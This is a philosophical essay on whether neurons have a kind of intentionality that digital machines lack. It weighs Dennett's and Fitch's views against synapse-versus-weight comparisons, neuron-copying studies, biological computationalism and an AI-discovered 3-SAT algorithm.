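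If that happened, researchers who saw the network become active during recall would not know whether it was retrieving a memory or checking for P. Many experiments in cognitive neuroscience look for the part of the brain that retrieves memories, and on this view there might be no such part. There might also be several plausible but contradictory ways of matching mental processes to brain activity. Gessell and De Brigard consider the reply that Dennett has only moved the bottom level from neurons to proteins. They answer that neurons remain as an intermediate level, and that the best description of them may not fit any of the jobs in the top-down analysis.

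The two descriptions can still fit together even if they mention different things. A firm's chart of who does what can be accurate without mentioning that an office worker wants a promotion. Someone only has to explain how wanting a promotion gets the invoices processed. Dennett's 2008 essay at least sketches such an explanation for neurons, proposing that the chemistry of reward harnesses their competition to control behaviour.

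The mismatch could also arise if neurons were simple switches, because a large network of switches might not divide neatly into encoders and retrievers either. Gessell and De Brigard have found a real risk in analysing the mind from the top down, but only part of that risk seems to come from treating neurons as agents.

Dennett's comments on other philosophers' papers suggest how he might have responded to the problem. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, published in the same issue of the journal *teorema*, Dennett (2018) counted himself among those who explain human minds by how they came about, rather than by analysing the "finished product" apart from its history. In a comment on David Spurrett's work, Dennett (2019) called his own sketches of neural competition "relatively vague and impressionistic" and welcomed a more detailed model by the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, in which possible actions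 compete within the brain. He approved of Cisek's contrast between this model and the traditional architecture of cognitive science.

So he might have been willing to drop encoders and retrievers altogether, but the aim of connecting the two levels would have been harder to give up, because he had written in 2017 that a complete science of consciousness would have to align people's mental states with the brain events that produce them.

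### Whether Dennett recanted

Reviewing this part of the 2017 book in Conscious Entities, Hankins announced that Dennett "has recanted". He gave much of the credit to the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who had argued that computers are parasitic on their users for energy, upkeep and interpretation. In Hankins's view, if human cognition is based on the needs of living neurons, computation alone cannot produce consciousness. Dennett could try to avoid this conclusion by appealing to the simulation of an entire brain, but Hankins did not think that would work. Hankins also found the book inconsistent, because Dennett denied that the brain is a digital computer and then described it as simulating a serial machine on parallel hardware. He was surprised that no other review he had seen mentioned Dennett's change of position.

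In the comments, the writer Scott Bakker replied that Dennett had been talking about nano-intentionality for some time, and that he had always treated both computation and intentionality as matters of interpretation. On his reading, a neuron's aims are "real enough" in that they support useful predictions, but Dennett was not attributing traditional metaphysical intentionality to the cell. Bakker still agreed with Hankins that the new view created problems for functionalism, including Dennett's own. Another commenter, Callan S., thought the change confirmed the old theory, since neurons with simple aims are what one would expect the lowest homunculi to be.

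Bakker has the stronger argument about intentionality. Dennett's statements about silicon in 2008 and about "stuff" in 2017 also show that he remained a functionalist, because he still defined minds by how their parts work together. He changed his view of what the parts have to do, which a functionalist can do without abandoning functionalism. The change is still considerable, since it implies that the orderly programs on which he had modelled the mind in the 1970s had the wrong structure.

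*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Dennett's later view, tries to show why a mind would need parts that care. Its main argument compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation keeps pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but a club's goals shift as members come and go because those goals consist of what the members want. The abstract proposes that genuine minds are like clubs, and that this is not true of the game-playing program AlphaGo or perhaps of today's language models. It also maintains that a non-biological system could have parts that care, which is roughly Dennett's position on silicon.

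The comparison may support the opposite conclusion. People lose neurons throughout their lives and usually go on wanting much the same things, so a person looks rather like the corporation. A defender could say that a single neuron is too small a part for its loss to be noticeable. But then it is unclear what evidence would show that a person's goals are made up of what the neurons want, rather than merely depending on neurons doing their jobs.

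## Whether a digital machine can modify itself in the relevant way

Dennett and Fitch agreed that existing computers differ from brains, but only Fitch attributed the difference to the chip. He holds that thought requires the ability to rearrange one's own material as cells do (premise 4), and that computers lack this ability (premise 5). Testing these premises requires examining what physically happens when a brain and a computer learn the same thing.

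### A synapse and a weight

Suppose a woman learns to recognise a new neighbour's voice, and engineers train an artificial neural network to recognise it too. The network consists of simple units joined by weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Modellers based the weight loosely on the synapse.

At one synapse in the woman's brain, the input is glutamate, a chemical that another neuron releases when the voice makes it fire. Fitch describes the NMDA receptor, a channel in the receiving cell's membrane, as a molecular AND gate because it opens only if glutamate has bound to it and the receiving cell has fired. Calcium then flows in and activates enzymes. The cell moves extra AMPA receptors, a different kind, into the synapse, and the spine that carries the synapse grows. The next time she hears the voice, the same amount of glutamate changes the voltage more, so the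 receiving cell is more likely to fire.

The network receives a recording as numbers and predicts who is speaking. A training program calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. If the error falls by 2 for each unit of increase in a weight of 0.50, and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.52. Physically, the processor writes new bits to memory, where tiny capacitors gain or lose charge. The next time the network receives a recording of that voice, the unit multiplies the same signal by 0.52, so the signal has slightly more effect on the unit's output.

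In both cases an event leaves a physical trace that alters how the system handles the next such event. Fitch wrote in a 2015 essay that silicon computers cannot "change their detailed material form—and thus their future computations". But electric charge is material, and moving it changes the network's future computations. Companies usually fix a model's weights before they release it, but the chip does not require this.

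### What the neuron does that the chip does not

Fitch could answer that moving charge is the wrong kind of change. The relevant feature may be that the neuron changes shape, makes the change itself, or keeps itself alive. Four examples help separate these possibilities. Flash memory, the storage in a phone, traps charge in its cells and holds it for years without power. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconnect after manufacture by loading a new configuration. The other two are a model that keeps learning after release and a program that simulates an amoeba.

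| | Does its shape change? | Does it change itself? | Does it maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flash memory | No, only its charge | No, a controller writes to it | No |
| FPGA | No, only which circuits connect | Some can rewrite part of their own configuration | No |
| Model that keeps learning | No, only stored charge | The whole system does, but a single weight does not | No |
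| Simulated amoeba | Only in the simulation | Only in the simulation | Only in the simulation |

Requiring a change in physical shape excludes the machines, as Fitch wants, because none of them grows a branch. But in his 2023 paper, Fitch explains that a neuron's shape matters because the thickness of a dendrite and the position of a synapse on it affect what the cell computes. Stored charge also affects what a machine computes, so this explanation gives no reason to prefer changes in shape to changes in charge. Nor does a change in shape seem to be enough for intentionality, since a car door changes shape in a collision and nobody thinks the dent is about the other car.

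The neuron also contains the machinery that detects the signal and builds the new receptors, whereas a memory cell just receives what a controller sends it. Fitch adds that training programs send error signals back through a whole network, while biologists know of no mechanism that could do this across many neurons, although signals do travel back through a single one. A neuron therefore relies much more on local information than a weight does. But whether something changes itself depends on where one draws its boundary. The computer as a whole, including its training program, does change itself, and a synapse could not change without proteins from the rest of the cell. Engineers have also built memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. If local self-modification were enough for nano-intentionality, memristors would have it too.

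Self-maintenance separates cells from all four machines. A neuron constantly replaces its own proteins and dies if it stops. Flash controllers can move data away from failing memory cells, but no flash chip makes new ones. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, Fitch lists damage and the distribution of nutrients among the things a cell responds to, so reading self-modification as self-maintenance fits his text. Self-maintenance is his best candidate, but it moves his position towards enactivism and away from the loop in the 2015 essay, which was about learning from the world. A cell can keep itself alive without learning much.

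In *Mind the matter* (2022), Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte suggest why self-maintenance might be important. They follow Tom Froese, who argued that things matter to an organism because its existence is precarious. They therefore favour robots that are made of soft, vulnerable materials and have to keep themselves within survivable limits. They reject the philosopher Hilary Putnam's remark that people could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter, but they think of life as a kind of organisation that does not require carbon. They draw on what Peter Godfrey-Smith calls fine-grained functionalism, which counts the small-scale activity of cells among the things a mind does. On this view, premise 5 is true of ordinary computers, but engineers could build a machine that made it false.

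Harrison and colleagues also discuss a dilemma that Ned Block raised for functionalists. A loose definition of a mind includes things that plainly have none, while a strict one excludes creatures that seem to have one. Fitch faces a similar dilemma, because a criterion of self-modification includes the memristor, but one of self-maintenance would exclude a visitor who talked sensibly about Paris and relied on technicians for every repair. Fitch could accept excluding the visitor, but he would need to explain what the visitor's words lacked.

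### Competition inside a program

Genetic algorithms already make candidate solutions compete, and a program can rewrite its own code, so software might supply selfish, self-modifying parts without any change in the hardware. Dennett answered that such processes only wait their turn rather than compete.

A defender of Fitch can strengthen that answer. Engineers deliberately design chips so that running a program doesn't physically alter them, and no transistor is harmed when a candidate solution loses the competition. A neuron that loses may wither, which changes the physical structure the brain thinks with.

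This is a real difference, but Fitch valued changes in a cell's form because they change its future computations. A universal computer with enough time and memory can perform any computation that a rewired version of it could. A chip's rigidity may therefore make it slow or wasteful, but does not limit which computations it can perform later. Fitch would have to say that the neuron's risk of dying contributes to meaning in some other way. That risk might explain why an outcome matters to a system, but it does not obviously explain why one of the system's states is about a neighbour's voice and another is about Paris.

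### Simulating the cell

Fitch compares cells with transistors, but Hankins asked on Conscious Entities in 2008 what would happen if a computer simulated the parts of an amoeba, perhaps even its molecules. The transistors would then only have to calculate what the molecules do. Since Fitch insists that nothing mystical happens in a cell, Hankins thought it was hard for Fitch to exclude computers so absolutely.

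By 2017 Hankins was more sceptical about simulation. He argued, again on Conscious Entities, that every simulation leaves something out, so if the biology of neurons matters, nobody can be sure that the missing part is unimportant. A reader, Luis Ferreira, replied that every explanation also leaves something out and that scientists are never certain. Another reader, commenting as SelfAwarePatterns, suggested that the quirks of individual neurons might average out across the millions of each type. If they don't, a model might have to include each neuron's proteins, DNA and fats, which would be possible in principle but vastly harder.

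Ferreira's reply deals well with missing details, because researchers can add a detail when they discover that it matters. It doesn't answer Christophe Menant, who argued in the same discussion that a living thing has purposes of its own and a simulation of life has only derived ones. Searle made a similar point when he said that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and adding detail to the simulation would not change that. A simulated calculator does add, however, so the dispute is over whether simulating aboutness would produce real aboutness, as simulating addition produces real addition, or whether it would fail to, as with rain.

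Fitch defines nano-intentionality as the rearrangement of matter, so simulating it does not produce it, just as simulating rain makes nothing wet. A simulated amoeba moves no cytoplasm, so by definition it lacks the capacity. But the definition cannot show that simulated thought is not real thought. *Can artificial systems become conscious*, which is about consciousness rather than intentionality, argues similarly that a simulated bodily process differs physically from a real one but may still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone does not show that consciousness requires biology.

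Suppose engineers replaced all of a person's neurons with accurate simulations and connected them to the person's real eyes and hands. The person would reach for a real cup of coffee and remember it the next day. Fitch's loop would still run from the thought to the cup and back, and the only difference would be that data changed instead of dendrites growing. Fitch would have to say that the person's thoughts were no longer about coffee, even though the person did everything with the cup that they had done before. He could hold that view, but he could no longer use the loop to support it.

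### A neuron copied by a network

Fitch's account also gives a large role to ordinary information processing, which Hankins thought might be perfectly computable. Fitch can reply that organisation only builds on a property that the cells must already have, just as wiring distributes a current but does not generate it. But then a cell must contribute something besides its signalling, because otherwise a component that produced the same signals would do just as well.

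Researchers have tested how closely an artificial component can copy those signals. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published the best-known study in 2021, and Beniaguev's thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reprints it. They simulated more than 200 hours of activity under random input in a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output to the millisecond.

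A much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, needed a network with a single hidden unit. For the realistic cell, the first network that met their standard had seven layers of 128 channels and looked back over 153 milliseconds of input. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body. It scored 0.9911 for predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating moments with a spike from moments without one. They later found that other networks with five to eight layers did about as well. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

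Fitch cites the study in his 2023 paper as evidence that a neuron is far more powerful than a unit in an artificial network. The study supports that claim, but it also supports the functionalists, because an artificial network matched the cell. However, the researchers copied a computer model rather than a living neuron, and the comparison left out growth and repair. A cell cannot grow a branch or heal in 153 milliseconds. Fitch notes that models of this kind can "freeze" the dendrites, and he accepts that researchers may treat a cell's form as fixed in studies of millisecond-scale events. The study therefore provides little evidence about the capacity that his philosophical argument depends on.

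Computers may be able to model a neuron's growth. Beniaguev describes a rule by Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel in which a synapse strengthens while calcium is above one threshold and weakens while it is above another, and he reports that it could explain all the known effects of this kind. But he thinks that ion channels elsewhere in the cell probably change too, by rules that nobody has yet found. He also suggests that a neuron makes and drops connections to select about 1,000 useful inputs from about 100,000 within reach, which is a search, a type of process that computers can carry out.

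Later researchers have mostly studied signalling in more detail. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues at the Hebrew University measured a neuron's complexity by how hard it was to copy. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* reports that they compared digital models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. The human neurons were harder to copy. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes this to the human neurons' larger and more complex dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply.

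Other work accounts for the variation in a real neuron's responses to the same input. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) presents a model that learns the whole range of a cell's responses to a given current, and compares the results with recordings from human cortex. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends a related method from one neuron to an entire cell type.

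A copy may not need to be this elaborate. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, found that models equivalent to simple artificial neurons explained most of the variation in activity across several brain regions and species. By contrast, *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes single pyramidal neurons as powerful, general-purpose analog computing units. Both could be right, since a neuron may rarely use its full capacity. Either way, the evidence gives little reason to think that a digital machine could not reproduce a neuron's signalling, so Fitch's case depends on growth and self-maintenance.

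### When the algorithm depends on the material

Comparing a neuron's output with a network's assumes that researchers can separate a neuron's computation from its material. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru challenged that assumption in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, published online in 2025. They agree that brains compute but argue that consciousness depends on a biological kind of computation. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their description of it as "scale-inseparable, substrate-dependent multiscale processing".

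Anyone can change a laptop's program without changing its circuits. Milinkovic and Aru argue that a brain's program and hardware can't be separated so cleanly, because processes at different scales constantly affect one another. Brains also combine discrete spikes with continuous chemical and electrical changes, and a limited energy supply shapes all of these processes. In Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), they conclude that people trying to create synthetic consciousness should look for "the right kind of computing matter" rather than the right program. The survey *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that they allow that a non-biological material could qualify if it computed in the same way.

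Milinkovic and Aru's argument is close to Fitch's view that neurons have no clear division between hardware and software, and it would give him a reason to treat the material as essential. But their argument is about consciousness, so it would need a further step to show that an unconscious machine's symbols could not be about anything.

The blog SelfAwarePatterns replied that they had misunderstood software, because a running program is a configuration of the hardware. In a computer made of mechanical switches, for example, the switches would be set differently for different tasks. In that sense the algorithm is always in the material, and a computer is unusual only because its owner can reconfigure it so quickly. A reader objected that loading a program is easily reversible and does not rewire the machine, whereas a brain alters its hardware in normal use.

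The reader described the difference accurately, but reversibility seems to have little to do with meaning. If a surgeon could restore a brain to its exact state from the previous day, the thoughts about Paris it had in between would still have been about Paris. Burning a program permanently into a chip would not give the program's symbols any meaning.

The blog's author also doubted that mixing discrete and continuous signals matters much, because neural activity varies from one occasion to the next anyway. A digital copy only has to keep its rounding errors smaller than that variation. On scale, Beniaguev suspects that evolution, like engineers, favours clean divisions between parts because each part can then improve separately. He calls such ideas hunches, but the spike, an all-or-nothing signal shared by many kinds of neurons, is a good example. The energy budget may explain why brains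 evolved as they did, but it does not explain why a less efficient machine could not have thoughts about things such as Paris.

### An algorithm its makers did not have

In 2015 Fitch also wrote that machines understand things only to the extent that their makers and programmers do, and that any intelligence in AI comes "solely from their creators".

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presented a counterexample. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but these still took exponential time, and many results in the field assumed that no method could avoid this. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c, so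 that assumption was false. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models found the core of the algorithm with no human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a separate refutation by OpenAI's AI, which came with a machine-checked proof.

Anthropic's staff could not have given the model a method they did not have, so Fitch's statement is wrong as a claim about competence. Nobody gives a teacher sole credit for a new theorem that a student later proves, and the same reasoning applies if Fitch credits the makers because they built and trained the model.

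The result does not show that the model's symbols were intrinsically about 3-SAT. Natural selection produced eyes that focus light without any thoughts about optics, and an algorithm works whether or not the process that found it involved any meaning. Fitch can still say that the symbols are about 3-SAT because mathematicians read them that way, but he then has to accept that a system can make an important discovery without intrinsic aboutness. People who think such a discovery requires understanding will take this as a reason to reject premise 4, but those who separate meaning from performance will not.

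Fitch's theory has difficulty with mathematics because nobody can see or touch a logical problem such as 3-SAT. His loop through the body might explain how a thought can be about a cup of coffee, but a human mathematician has no more physical contact with 3-SAT than a computer does. If the mathematician's thoughts are still about 3-SAT, something other than direct contact must connect them to it, and Fitch has not shown that a computer lacks that connection.
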